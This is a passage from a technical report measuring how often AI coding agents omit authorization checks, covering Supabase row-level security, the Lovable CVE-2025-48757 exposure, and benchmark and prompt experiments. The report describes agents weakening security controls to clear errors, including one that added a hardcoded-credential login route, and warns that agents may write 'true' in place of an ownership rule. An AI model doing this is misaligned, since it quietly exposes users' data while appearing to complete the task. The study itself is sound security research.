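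### Ownership rules that disappear in translation

SusVibes omits the security rule from its requests by design. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested what happens when the request includes the rule. They gave Claude 372 sentences about who may do what and asked it to translate each into Rego, a language for writing access policies. An application can send its requests to Open Policy Agent, a separate program that applies the Rego rules and returns a decision.

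For the sentence "Customers may read their own invoices", the result should look roughly like this:

```rego
allow if {
    input.subject.role == "customer"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "invoice"
    input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
}
```

The last condition expresses the words "their own". Without it, the rule is still valid code, and every customer may read every invoice.

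Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared a single plain prompt with a longer procedure that splits the input sentence into parts and checks the result. They report that 60% of the ownership rules from the plain prompt lacked the ownership condition, even though the sentence stated it and the prompt asked the model to preserve the meaning.

The 60% figure represents three of five rules. The plain prompt produced code for only 77 of the 372 sentences, and five of those mentioned ownership. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 88%. Code from the same prompt also omitted conditions on a record's status, such as "pending", from four of nine rules.

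The count may also be slightly off. The researchers acknowledge that their automatic search for role conditions missed valid ones written in an unfamiliar form. The search for ownership conditions could have missed some too, because the plain prompt didn't specify field names. A rule that compared `input.record.patient` with `input.user.id` would protect the record but might not match the search pattern.

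The longer procedure included the ownership condition in all five rules. This result is less impressive because one of the procedure's steps looks for phrases such as "their own records" and sends the code back if the condition is missing. But a check like this could be an easy precaution when somebody has written the policy down.

The model in the study translated single sentences rather than building web backends, and it had no database or neighbouring endpoints to consult, so the 60% can't be used as an omission rate for generated applications. The result does support what Tenzai's researchers observed in their test applications, where agents broke some authorization rules stated in the prompts. Putting the policy in the prompt makes a missing check easier to recognise as a flaw, but the model may still leave the check out.

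## How framework defaults and prompts change the rate

The effect of a missing check depends partly on the stack, meaning the framework, database and hosting that the application runs on. On some stacks, access is open until somebody adds a check, so forgetting one exposes data while the application still appears to work. On others, access is closed until somebody allows it, so the same oversight breaks a page and the owner asks for a repair. One model could therefore have very different omission rates on two stacks. It could also have different rates for two prompts that ask for the same application.

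### Open and closed defaults

The invoice API uses Flask, a Python framework that leaves an endpoint open to everyone until the developer adds something like `@login_required`. Express, a popular JavaScript framework, has the same default. Because of a default like this, the older endpoints in FrameOps stayed open when the agent protected only the new ones.

A developer can reverse Flask's default with a few lines that run before every endpoint:

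```python
PUBLIC = {"login", "list_plans"}

@app.before_request
def require_login():
    if request.endpoint not in PUBLIC and not current_user.is_authenticated:
        abort(401)
```

Visitors now get an error from every new endpoint until somebody adds it to the list of public endpoints. If the agent forgets to add the price page, the first visitor who tries to open it will see that error, and the owner will probably hear about it.

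This prevents missing login checks, like those on the open endpoints in DryRun's test, but Bob can still read Alice's invoice 41 because he has logged in. A framework can refuse all visitors without any information about the application, but it needs a rule about who owns the invoice to refuse Bob and admit Alice.

A simple calculation shows how much a closed default could help. Suppose an agent forgets a share f of the access rules it should write. With an open default, each forgotten rule leaves data exposed, so the omission rate is f. With a closed default, a forgotten rule exposes nothing until someone repairs the resulting error. If a share w of those repairs let in too many people, the rate is at most:

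f × w

With f = 20% and w = 25%, the closed default reduces the rate from 20% to 5%. (This ignores rules that are too generous from the start.)

Nobody has measured w, but it isn't zero. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they studied to fixes that weakened a security control to clear an error. These were mainly cases of broken access control. In one application, a Supabase authentication error was blocking login, so the agent added a second login route with a hardcoded username and password.

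People may also take a long time to notice that access is too narrow. OpenEMR's physicians had no access to prescriptions for about two months before anyone complained. The education application with the reversed access check blocked its logged-in users. Lovable was nonetheless featuring it on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

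### Row-level security in PostgreSQL and Supabase

A database can also apply a closed default to ownership, because it stores who owns what. Supabase uses PostgreSQL. As PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains, a new table has no row policies by default, so anyone with permission to read the table can read every row. Once a developer enables row-level security, users get only the rows that a policy allows, or none if there is no policy. The table's owner is usually exempt, so a backend that connects as the owner gets no protection.

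For the billing service, if each account has one user, the rule could look like this in Supabase:

```sql
alter table invoices enable row level security;

create policy "customers read their own invoices"
  on invoices for select to authenticated
  using (account_id = auth.uid());
```

The first statement blocks access to the database table, and the second allows only the access that is needed. Replacing the last condition with `true` would give every logged-in user access. The table below compares the possible settings, assuming that both visitors and logged-in users have permission to query the database table.

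| State of the `invoices` table | Alice reads her invoice | Bob reads Alice's invoice | A visitor reads it | Does the page look broken to Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row-level security off | yes | yes | yes | no |
| on, with no policy | no | no | no | yes |
| on, with a policy that lets everyone read | yes | yes | yes | no |
| on, with a policy that lets any logged-in user read | yes | yes | no | no |
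| on, with the policy above | yes | no | no | no |

Three of the five settings expose Alice's invoice to Bob, and Alice wouldn't notice a problem with any of those three. A closed default therefore helps most if whoever fixes the empty page writes the ownership condition. An agent whose only goal is to make the page work can write `true` instead of that condition.

The default in Supabase has also depended on how the developer creates the table. Supabase's *Securing your API*, an older guide, explains that tables made in the dashboard have row-level security enabled, but tables made with SQL commands don't. A coding agent would normally write SQL, so its tables would start open, unlike those a person makes in the dashboard.

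The newer guide, Supabase's *Row Level Security*, tells developers to enable the feature for every table in an exposed schema (a group of tables that the API can reach) and to write a policy for each operation. It also recommends testing what the database should allow and refuse, for both visitors and logged-in users. Tests for the invoices would need at least two logged-in users, since Alice and Bob have the same database role.

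### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

Where a Lovable application's browser code queried Supabase directly, a missing row-level rule could mean that no authorization check protected the data at all.

In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding this problem on 20 March 2025 while examining Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. He edited one of the browser's requests and got the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. This worked because no row-level rule limited what a holder of Supabase's anonymous key could read. Palmer first suspected a leaked key, but the anonymous key is public by design.

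Palmer and a colleague at Replit then tested the sites on Lovable Launched, a public showcase. They got the list of sites from the showcase's database, which also lacked row-level security. Their script opened each site's homepage, recorded its requests to outside services, and changed each request to fetch all the data. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints across 170 of the 1,645 sites (10.3%).

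The 10.3% is a prevalence, and it could be too high or too low. The script opened only homepages and never logged in, so it would have missed unprotected tables used on other pages. But some of the data may have been public on purpose, and Palmer doesn't describe a step for excluding it. The 303 endpoints don't give an omission rate either, because he doesn't report how many endpoints the script tested. Two of the six endpoints he lists as examples are server functions that return access tokens, not tables, and a row-level rule on a table wouldn't by itself protect those.

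The 10.3% can't be compared with the 71% from Crissy Field's scan, which covered only Lovable projects that used Supabase.

When Palmer checked Linkable again on 24 May, row-level security seemed to work for logged-in users. But when he removed the header that identified him as logged in, he could read everything and add records. He created one with its payment status set to "paid", which bypassed the site's payment system. Like the deletion flaw in Tenzai's shop, this one appeared only when the caller wasn't logged in.

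Palmer notified Lovable on 21 March and again on 14 April, the day another engineer publicly demonstrated the same problem. He published the vulnerability on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In his technical note, *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) blames insufficient default policies that may not match what an application is supposed to allow.

Lovable disputes this. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, includes the company's position that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), which tracks changes to the entry, shows that the original description from May didn't mention a dispute. It also lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

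Lovable's position is partly reasonable, because only the customer can decide who should see an invoice. But a platform could deny all access to a new table until the customer, or the agent on the customer's behalf, writes a rule. The customer would still be responsible for the rule, but forgetting it would no longer expose the data.

MITRE classified the vulnerability as CWE-863, incorrect authorization. The Replit disclosure had proposed three other categories. None of the four is CWE-862, missing authorization, even though some of the projects had no row-level security.

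### Public hosting

In May 2026, the security company Red Access reported about 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with AI coding tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Press accounts differ on these numbers, so they are best treated as approximate. Some of the hosting platforms made applications public unless the owner changed a setting.

Dividing 5,000 by 380,000 gives 1.3%, but this isn't an omission rate, because many of the assets were presumably meant to be public. Whether the same code counts as flawed can depend on the hosting default. A sales dashboard without a login may be acceptable if only colleagues can open its address, but it leaks sales data if the platform publishes it to everyone.

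### What BaxBench shows about frameworks

BaxBench has models write the same small backends in 14 frameworks, so it seems useful for comparing stacks. Vero and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 did worse in less popular languages and in frameworks that spread an application over several files. It wrote fewer working programs with Rust's Actix and PHP's Lumen, and more of the working ones were vulnerable. That result covers all kinds of vulnerability, not just missing authorization checks.

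They also report results for the two access-control categories by framework, combining all the models they tested. The table shows some of the results for prompts without security instructions, as shares of the working programs that the relevant exploit could test.

| Framework | Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | Improper access control (CWE-284) |
|---|---|---|
| Express (JavaScript) | 0% | 13% |
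| Koa (JavaScript) | 0% | 28% |
| Fastify (JavaScript) | 0% | 31% |
| Flask (Python) | 8% | 7% |
| Django (Python) | 10% | 3% |
| Rails (Ruby) | 50% | 19% |
| Lumen (PHP) | 62% | 16% |

Fastify has one of the lowest rates in the first column and the highest of all 14 frameworks in the second, so the results don't support a general ranking of frameworks. Neither column measures authorization alone, because the Unsubscribe scenario dominates the first and path traversal probably affects the second.

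The first column may mostly reflect how many Unsubscribe programs worked in each framework. The exploit succeeded on 68% of those programs overall. If that rate held in every framework, Lumen's 62% would mean that about nine in ten of its tested programs were Unsubscribe programs. The three zeros could mean that few or no JavaScript versions of Unsubscribe passed the functional tests.

The benchmark also doesn't test open against closed defaults, because changing the framework also changes the language, the available packages and the number of files. Programs that need a database use SQLite, which has no row-level security, so the results can't be applied to Supabase. A better experiment would keep the model, the policy and the framework fixed, and change only whether a new endpoint or table starts open or closed.

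### Security reminders and access control

BaxBench gives clearer evidence about prompts. Vero and colleagues tried three versions of each prompt: one without security instructions, one with a general reminder to follow good security practice, and one that also described the weaknesses that the exploits would test for. These are the shares of working programs on which the exploit succeeded:

| Scenario and weakness | No security instructions | General reminder | Weaknesses described |
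|---|---|---|---|
| Unsubscribe, incorrect authorization | 68% | 57% | 43% |
| SecretStorage, improper access control | 51% | 48% | 37% |
| Wiki, cross-site scripting | 82% | 45% | 10% |
| SongDownloader, path traversal | 73% | 53% | 8% |
| Logger, log injection | 100% | 96% | 32% |
| ZipToTxt, resource exhaustion | 83% | 81% | 78% |

Describing the weakness in the prompt greatly reduced cross-site scripting and path traversal, but most of the access-control failures remained. One possible reason is that the prompt contained only MITRE's general definition of incorrect authorization, which doesn't specify who may do what in the application. A model needs that information to write an authorization check, whereas a general warning can be enough for it to prevent path traversal.

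This explanation is tentative. Resource exhaustion in ZipToTxt hardly changed either, so access control isn't the only category in which the descriptions had little effect. The columns also cover different programs, because each includes only those that passed the functional tests, and describing the weaknesses generally reduced how many passed.

### Replaying 70 flaws with different prompts

Deng and colleagues tested more directly how the instructions, the model and the agent's setup affect security. They randomly chose 70 flaws from their audit of 200 deployed applications, covering every failure mode except hallucination. For each one, they restored the code to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

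The baseline configuration used GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing. There were three runs for each of the 70 flaws in each of the eight configurations, or 1,680 runs in total.

| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned, of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
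| Agent has a security-hardening skill (a set of reusable instructions) | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the rate from 25.7% to 11.0%. The three runs for each flaw aren't independent, so the 210 runs carry less information than 210 separate flaws would. But even with only 70 independent results per configuration, the difference would be a little over twice its standard error, so it probably isn't chance. The differences for well-structured code, self-review and the stronger model are only one to six runs and may well be chance.

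The detailed technical prompt produced the worst result. After reading records of the agents' work, the researchers concluded that the agents followed the technical instructions literally and used less of their own judgment. In the billing service, "let customers download their invoices" leaves the agent to work out that ownership matters, while "Add an endpoint that finds the invoice by its number and returns a PDF" describes a complete feature with no ownership check.

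None of the prompts revealed the security requirement that the researchers were checking for. The 45.7% figure therefore reflects the danger of a detailed prompt that leaves out the access policy, and isn't evidence that a detailed policy would do harm.

These rates cover every type of flaw. The researchers don't report authorization separately, and their breakdown by failure mode gives only a rough indication of it. For hidden security rules, a broad category that probably includes most forgotten ownership checks, the flaw returned in 24.2% of baseline runs, 6.1% with the production-ready request and 36.4% with the technical prompt. For protections that an agent had added in one place but not another, the rates were 13.3%, 3.3% and 30.0%, based on only ten flaws.

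The researchers replayed only tasks that had already gone wrong once, so the baseline of 25.7% is also not an omission rate, and it doesn't show that newer agents avoid three quarters of such flaws. If an agent has a 25% chance of making a mistake on every task and replays only the tasks it got wrong, it will repeat about 25% of those mistakes without having improved.

Outcomes also varied across the three identical runs in 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and configuration. This is another reason not to rank DryRun's agents on a single build of each application.

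The experiment may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. Invicti's prompts asked for "production-ready" applications, and Calin found the resulting code safer than he had expected. Theori asked for "a simple board", with no similar cue. If the phrase affects authorization as much as it affects flaws in general, Invicti's results will look better than those of users who leave it out. Nobody has tested this on the two companies' applications.

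### Supplying the security requirements

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested the effect of adding security requirements to the prompt, which are more specific than a request for production-ready code. The experiment used BaxBench's 28 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Python framework FastAPI. A separate AI agent read each task, selected relevant requirements from a security manual that Farinha had written, and added them to the prompt. The agent had no information about the tests.

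Without the requirements, 17 of the 26 working programs (65%) resisted every exploit, compared with 18 of 21 (86%) with them. Much of that increase came from the drop in working programs, since the number that both worked and were secure rose by only one. Farinha also compared the 17 scenarios in which all the security tests finished under both prompts. In four of these, the program was insecure only without the requirements, and in none was it insecure only with them. This also suggests that the requirements helped, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

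Some of the programs with requirements failed the functional tests because they rejected input that the tests treated as valid. One rejected the password "pass1" for being too short. A login service rejected a request that contained an email address, a password and a name, which was not in the specification. Farinha argues that such programs may be correct and the tests wrong.

Farinha distinguishes between a model that can't implement a security property and one that was never told the property was required. This distinction fits the third view of the evidence well, but his experiment can't show how much of the authorization problem is due to missing instructions. He reports no separate result for authorization. His manual contains general requirements, such as validating outside input, and these can't specify who owns an invoice. He also designed the manual and the selection tool, and no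 outside experts have reviewed the manual.

The BaxBench leaderboard, which Farinha cites, has results for the same model across all 14 frameworks. They imply that 65% of the model's working programs resisted every exploit when the prompt had no security instructions, 78% when it included a general security reminder, and 85% when it described the weaknesses. One paragraph of the prompt can therefore change a model's overall score by 20 percentage points.

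### What to report with a rate

Another team can reuse an omission rate only if it can tell how closely its own conditions match the study's. Researchers should therefore name the framework, database and hosting platform, with their versions, and state whether, by default, a new endpoint responds to visitors, a new table returns rows and a new application is public. They should also say whether the browser queries the database directly.

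For the prompt, they should publish the full text, including any skills or instruction files given to the agent. Readers need to see whether it contained the access policy, a general security reminder or a phrase such as "ready for production". The model, the number of runs and any repairs after the first attempt belong there too. A complete result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

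The agent left out 90 of 600 required ownership checks when the prompt was for "a simple billing app" and included no access policy. It built each application three times in Express, where endpoints are open by default.

Publishing a separate rate for each combination of stack and prompt is also better than publishing one average. If a study finds omission rates of 20% with an open default and 5% with a closed one, and half the required checks are on each, its average is 12.5%. A company with 90% of its checks on the open stack would expect a rate of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%, which it can calculate from the separate rates but not from the average.

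Auditors of deployed applications can rarely recover the original prompts, but they can usually identify the stack from the code. Deng and colleagues have the code of all 200 applications in their audit, so they could compare those that query Supabase directly from the browser with those that have a conventional backend.

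## Counting per endpoint, per resource, per task or per application

Two studies could test the same model with the same prompt and framework and still report very different rates if they count different things. The usual units are the endpoint, the resource, the task and the application.

### Four rates from one codebase

Suppose an agent builds a larger version of the billing service in response to four requests. As before, the login page and the price list need no authorization check.

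| Request to the agent | Resource | Endpoints that need a check | Checks missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let customers manage their invoices" | invoices | 4 | 1 |
| "Let customers save payment cards" | cards | 3 | 0 |
| "Add a profile page" | profiles | 2 | 0 |
| "Add a download button for invoices" | invoices | 1 | 1 |

This one codebase has four different rates:

- Per endpoint, 2 of the 10 that need a check lack it, which is 20%.
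- Per resource, meaning a kind of record, 1 of 3 is exposed, which is 33%.
- Per task, meaning one request to the agent, 2 of 4 introduced a flaw, which is 50%.
- Per application, 1 of 1 has a flaw, which is 100%.

If the owner fixes only the download endpoint, the endpoint rate falls to 10% and the task rate to 25%. The resource and application rates stay the same, because Bob can still read Alice's invoice through another endpoint.

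"Task" and "resource" each have several meanings. In BaxBench a task is a whole small backend, in SusVibes it is one feature of an existing project, and in Veracode's tests it is part of a function. "Resource" can mean a kind of record, as it does here, or a single record such as invoice 41. If a study counts single records, the result depends mostly on how many customers the service has. Counting kinds of record works better, and it suits applications that query Supabase directly from the browser, because these may have few endpoints of their own but need access rules for each database table.

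### One missing line and eleven endpoints

In FrameOps, the application where an agent protected the new endpoints and forgot the old ones, eleven endpoints stayed open. Whether that is one flaw or eleven depends partly on how the owner would repair it:

```javascript
// one repair: a single line above all the endpoints
app.use(validateApiKey)

// or eleven repairs, one for each endpoint
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', validateApiKey, handler)
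```

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organisations that assign CVE numbers to published vulnerabilities should give separate numbers to flaws that are "Independently Fixable", and a single number if they are unsure. The flaws in FrameOps could get separate numbers or just one, since the owner can fix the endpoints one at a time or all at once. The rules leave the interpretation to the assigner's judgment, but this uncertainty is a reason to assign one number.

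A CVE record gives people a common name for a problem, but one record can cover many missing checks, so the number of records is a poor measure of how often a check is missing. For example, CVE-2025-48757 is the single record for the Lovable vulnerability, which Palmer found at 303 endpoints on 170 sites.

An omission rate should count all eleven endpoints, because its denominator is endpoints. If FrameOps had 20 endpoints that needed the key (an invented number), the rate would be 11/20, or 55%. Counting one flaw and dividing by 20 would give 5%, which isn't a valid rate for either unit because it divides flaws by endpoints. A study of how often agents make this kind of mistake could reasonably count one flaw and divide by the number of times an agent added a protection that was also needed elsewhere.

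OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) explains that people who test by hand tend to list a repeated flaw once, while automated tools list every instance. OWASP therefore asked its data donors only how many applications had each weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four.

### From endpoints to applications

If endpoints were independent, a short formula would convert a rate per endpoint into a share of applications. Let p be the chance that an endpoint lacks a check it needs, and n the number of endpoints that need one. The chance that a given endpoint is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

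share of applications affected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Endpoints that need a check | Applications affected if p = 2% | Applications affected if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 220 | 99% | 89% |

The last row uses the median number of endpoints in the codebases that Duarte and colleagues tested, though some of those endpoints would need no check. At p = 2%, one researcher could report that fewer than a fifth of applications have the flaw and another that nearly all do, only because they tested applications of different sizes.

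The table also shows that the share of applications is a poor measure of progress, because it can change little even when a model improves a lot. Halving p nearly halves the share among the smallest applications, but only lowers it from 99% to 89% among the largest.

Solving the formula for p shows that the 64% rate Deng and colleagues found for broken access control could come from a p of about 10% with 10 endpoints or 0.5% with 220.

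Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes OWASP as saying that 3.73% of tested applications had a weakness in the broken access control category, and also that 100% had some form of broken access control. The same arithmetic may explain the difference, if the 3.73% is an average over the category's forty weaknesses. OWASP collected its data one weakness at a time and describes the figure as an average. If each weakness appeared independently in 3.73% of applications, about 78% (1 − 0.9627⁴⁰) would have at least one, and the share could reach 100% if the weaknesses tended to appear in different applications. But OWASP also says the 3.73% had "one or more" of the forty, which contradicts this reading, so the figure is unsafe to use as the share of applications with broken access control.

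### Why the formula overstates the spread

The formula assumes that a missing check on one endpoint says nothing about the next, and the audit's own numbers show that this is wrong. Deng and colleagues found 339 access-control flaws in 200 applications, an average of 1.695 each. If the flaws had landed at random, the number per application would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share with none is e raised to minus the average:

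e^(−1.695) ≈ 0.18

If the flaws had been spread at random, about 163 applications (82%) would have had at least one. Only 128 (64%) did, so the flaws were concentrated in fewer applications.

Some of this is because large applications have more room for flaws. If access control made up the same 28.6% of flaws at every size, the audit's results by size imply that scattering access-control flaws at random within each size group would affect about 77% of the applications. By this rough estimate, size accounts for about five of the 18 percentage points between 82% and 64%.

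The rest probably comes from causes shared by endpoints in the same application. The framework may leave new endpoints open, the agent may never have recorded who owns what, or it may have copied one faulty endpoint several times. The true clustering may be stronger than these numbers show, because the researchers merged similar reports. They don't say how they counted FrameOps, but eleven open endpoints could easily have become one entry.

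Flaws are also unevenly spread across established projects. Yang and colleagues found an average of about two flaws per application in 57 open-source applications, but the content-management system Strapi had 12 and JumpServer, a tool for controlling access to servers, had 10, while 13 applications had none. Counts this uneven would be very unlikely if flaws were scattered at random, although the researchers may also have searched some applications more thoroughly than others.

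When omissions cluster in some applications, fewer applications have a flaw at the same average omission rate. For example, if half the applications in a study never omit a check and the other half omit 4%, the average is still 2%. With 50 endpoints each, about 44% of the applications would have a flaw, compared with the 64% in the table. Estimating the omission rate from the share of flawed applications while ignoring clustering will therefore give a rate that is too low.

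### Per application and per line of code

Deng and colleagues also divided the flaws by lines of code. Their results by size cover all 1,186 vulnerabilities, not just access control:

| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

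Dividing one column of this table by the other shows that the applications in the largest group have about 22 times as much code on average as those in the smallest, but only about six times as many flaws. Which group looks safer therefore depends on whether flaws are counted per application or relative to the amount of code.

Much of the extra code in a larger application may be page layout or other code that needs no authorization check, and the auditing agents may have missed more flaws in the larger codebases. We therefore can't conclude that agents become more careful as an application grows.

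Lines of code are a poor measure of how many places need an authorization check. A short file of endpoints may need twenty checks, while a long page of charts may need only one. The table therefore can't show whether models omit a larger share of the required checks in bigger applications, as Theori claims. Deng and colleagues could test that claim with the code they already have by counting the required checks in each size group.

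### Theori's small builds and the audit

Theori's researchers found fewer authorization flaws than they expected in small applications, while Deng and colleagues found broken access control in most of theirs. These results differ less than they appear to, but it is easy to use the wrong calculation to show this.

Help Net Security reports 434 flaws in 28 applications, with IDOR making up 11% of the findings in the small builds. Multiplying 434 by 0.11 and dividing by 28 gives 1.7 authorization flaws per application. The audit's 339 flaws in 200 applications also come to 1.7 per application.

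This match is an accident. The 11% applies only to the small builds, which had 196 of the 434 flaws. SecurityWeek gives that split, and Xint gives the counts behind both percentages:

| Applications | Number | Authorization or access-control flaws | Per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theori, small builds | 27 | 22 | 0.8 |
| Theori, rewritten CMS | 1 | 66 | 66 |
| Theori, all | 28 | 88 | 3.1 |
| Deng and colleagues, all | 200 | 339 | 1.7 |
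| Deng and colleagues, up to 5,000 lines | 15 | about 9 (estimated) | about 0.6 |

Theori's average of 3.1 flaws across all its applications isn't representative of any of them, because one application had three quarters of the flaws. It makes more sense to compare only the small applications in each study. Deng and colleagues don't report access control flaws by application size, but applying their overall access control share of 28.6% to the 2.13 flaws per small application gives about 0.6. On this estimate, the study with the reassuring conclusion found slightly more authorization flaws per small application than the study with the alarming one.

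If Theori's 22 flaws were scattered at random over the 27 builds, they would affect about 15 builds, or 56%, which isn't far from the audit's 64%. The 56% would be lower if the flaws were clustered in fewer builds.

The comparison is rough. Deng and colleagues' category is wider and includes weaknesses such as path traversal. Xint counts those separately, and adding its ten such findings would raise Theori's figure from 0.8 to 1.2. The audit's figure depends on only 15 applications and assumes that access control's share of flaws was the same in small ones. Xint also doesn't report how many lines the small builds have.

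The totals for all kinds of flaw differ widely. Theori found about 7.3 per small build, compared with 2.1 in the audit's smallest group, and resource exhaustion explains only part of the gap. The two teams evidently had different standards for what to report, so the similar authorization counts could be partly luck. Those counts don't contradict each other, but they don't establish a common rate either.

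### How precise a rate is

The audit's 64% comes from 128 of 200 applications, and another random sample would have given a slightly different share. The standard error, which measures that variation, is:

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 70%, using Wilson's method, which is more reliable in small samples than adding and subtracting two standard errors. It is therefore safe to conclude that the share is a clear majority among the 984 deployed applications the researchers sampled from.

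The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for flaws that the auditors missed, disputes about what an owner intended, or applications that could not have been selected. The 75.5% from the earlier version of the study is outside the interval.

That calculation treats each application as one observation, which is reasonable because the researchers picked applications at random. They didn't pick endpoints at random, and because flaws cluster, each additional endpoint from the same application adds less information about agents in general. Counting such repeated measurements as separate evidence is what statisticians call pseudoreplication.

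A standard correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses to explain why related test items need grouping:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of endpoints per application, and ρ measures how similar endpoints in the same application are, from 0 (no more similar than endpoints in different applications) to 1 (each application's endpoints are all sound or all flawed). Suppose a study covers 200 applications with 50 endpoints each and finds that 2% of the 10,000 endpoints lack a required check. If the endpoints were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.7% to 2.3%. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 10,000 endpoints carry as much information as about 930 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 1.1% to 2.9%.

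The corrected standard error in that example is 3.3 times the uncorrected one, a ratio that isn't extreme. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites model evaluations in which the corrected error was more than three times the uncorrected one.

The correction needs enough groups, and *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50. DryRun's test had two applications, and Theori's 27 small builds are versions of two products. Adding endpoints, or even more builds of the same message board, wouldn't show how models handle other kinds of application. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes an alternative for small studies, in which each group has its own success rate and the researcher estimates how much those rates vary. Here, each application would have its own p. A simpler method is to repeatedly resample whole applications with replacement,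 recalculate the rate each time, and measure how much it varies.

None of this is necessary for measuring a single application. If a tester has correctly checked all ten endpoints of the billing service, the service's omission rate is exactly 20%. That result becomes uncertain when someone uses it to predict the rate in another application.

### Which unit to use

| Question | What to count | Larger billing service |
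|---|---|---|
| How reliably does the agent write the checks that a policy requires? | endpoints that need a check | 2 of 10 lack it |
| Which data can the wrong people reach? | resources, with the number of people affected | invoices |
| How often does asking for a feature introduce a flaw? | tasks, including repeated runs | 2 of 4 |
| How likely is an application to have the problem at all? | applications, grouped by size | 1 of 1 |
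| How much repair work is there? | separate fixes | 2 |

The first row matters most for the dispute about AI-written backends, because the endpoint rate doesn't automatically rise with the size of the application. Its weakness is that an endpoint may need several checks. The team workspace needs one rule for members and another for guests, so an endpoint that enforces only one of them is only partly correct. A study can count each required rule at each endpoint separately, as long as it discloses this.

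The share of applications affected is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a site, or to a platform deciding how many customers to warn. It should always be reported with the number of endpoints, or at least broken down by application size.

A study can avoid most of these choices by publishing one row of counts for each application:

- endpoints in total, and how many need a check under the stated policy
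- how many of those lack the check, have a wrong one, or remain undetermined
- resources that need protection, and how many are exposed
- requests made to the agent, and how many introduced a flaw
- separate fixes needed, with the rule for merging similar reports

For the larger billing service, the first two lines would be 12 endpoints, 10 that need a check, 2 that lack one, none with a wrong check and none undetermined. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they need and see whether a few applications account for most of the flaws.

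The measured rate also depends on how results are averaged. Suppose one application lacks a required check on 2 of 100 endpoints and another on 2 of 10. Pooling the endpoints gives each one equal weight and yields 4 of 110, or 3.6%, while averaging the two applications' rates gives each application equal weight and yields 11%. Yang and colleagues averaged by repository because one of their 35 repositories supplied 15 of the 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. Their tool flagged 88.4% of all the vulnerable versions and an average of 85.2% per repository. That gap is small, but it could be much larger in a collection that mixes two-endpoint test programs with a content-management system.

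## Attributing the flaw to AI and comparing it with human code

To show that AI is worse at authorization than people are, researchers need a carefully counted omission rate for AI-written backends, a human rate to compare it with, and a way to decide which flaws came from an AI. The last two are harder to get for missing checks than for most other flaws.

### From the fix back to an AI tool

Researchers usually trace a flaw to its source with a method called SZZ, named after its inventors. They start with the commit that fixed the flaw, take the lines it removed or changed, and run `git blame` to find the commit that last touched each line before the fix. Those commits are the suspected sources of the flaw.

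The next step is to look for traces of an AI tool in each suspect commit. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checks the account name, the author's name and email address, and any "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message. Other traces, such as the Claude Code folder and the Lovable page metadata that Deng and colleagues searched for, belong to a whole project.

Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents on the Patch Path* that project-wide traces, such as a configuration folder, are weaker evidence than a signature on a commit. A signature suggests that an agent took part in that commit, while a configuration folder shows only that someone set the tool up. They searched the commits cited in GitHub's reviewed security advisories and found AI traces for 498 advisories. They excluded 29 because a person's name had matched a tool's name (Claude and Devin are both first names). Of the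 remaining 469 advisories, 448 had a signature and 21 had only project files.

Segal and colleagues studied repairs, so a Claude signature on a commit linked to an advisory may mean that Claude helped fix a flaw that a person wrote. A study of flaws has to look for the signature on the commit that introduced the flaw.

Many AI-written commits have no signature, because developers can delete it or paste code from a chat window. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to detect such commits. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) describes a detector that labels code as human or AI, which its developers applied to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. A detector can find unsigned AI code, but it also makes mistakes. If AI wrote 10% of the code in a collection, and a detector recognised 90% of that but wrongly flagged 5% of the human code, a third of the code it labelled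 as AI would be human.

### Why a missing check is hard to trace

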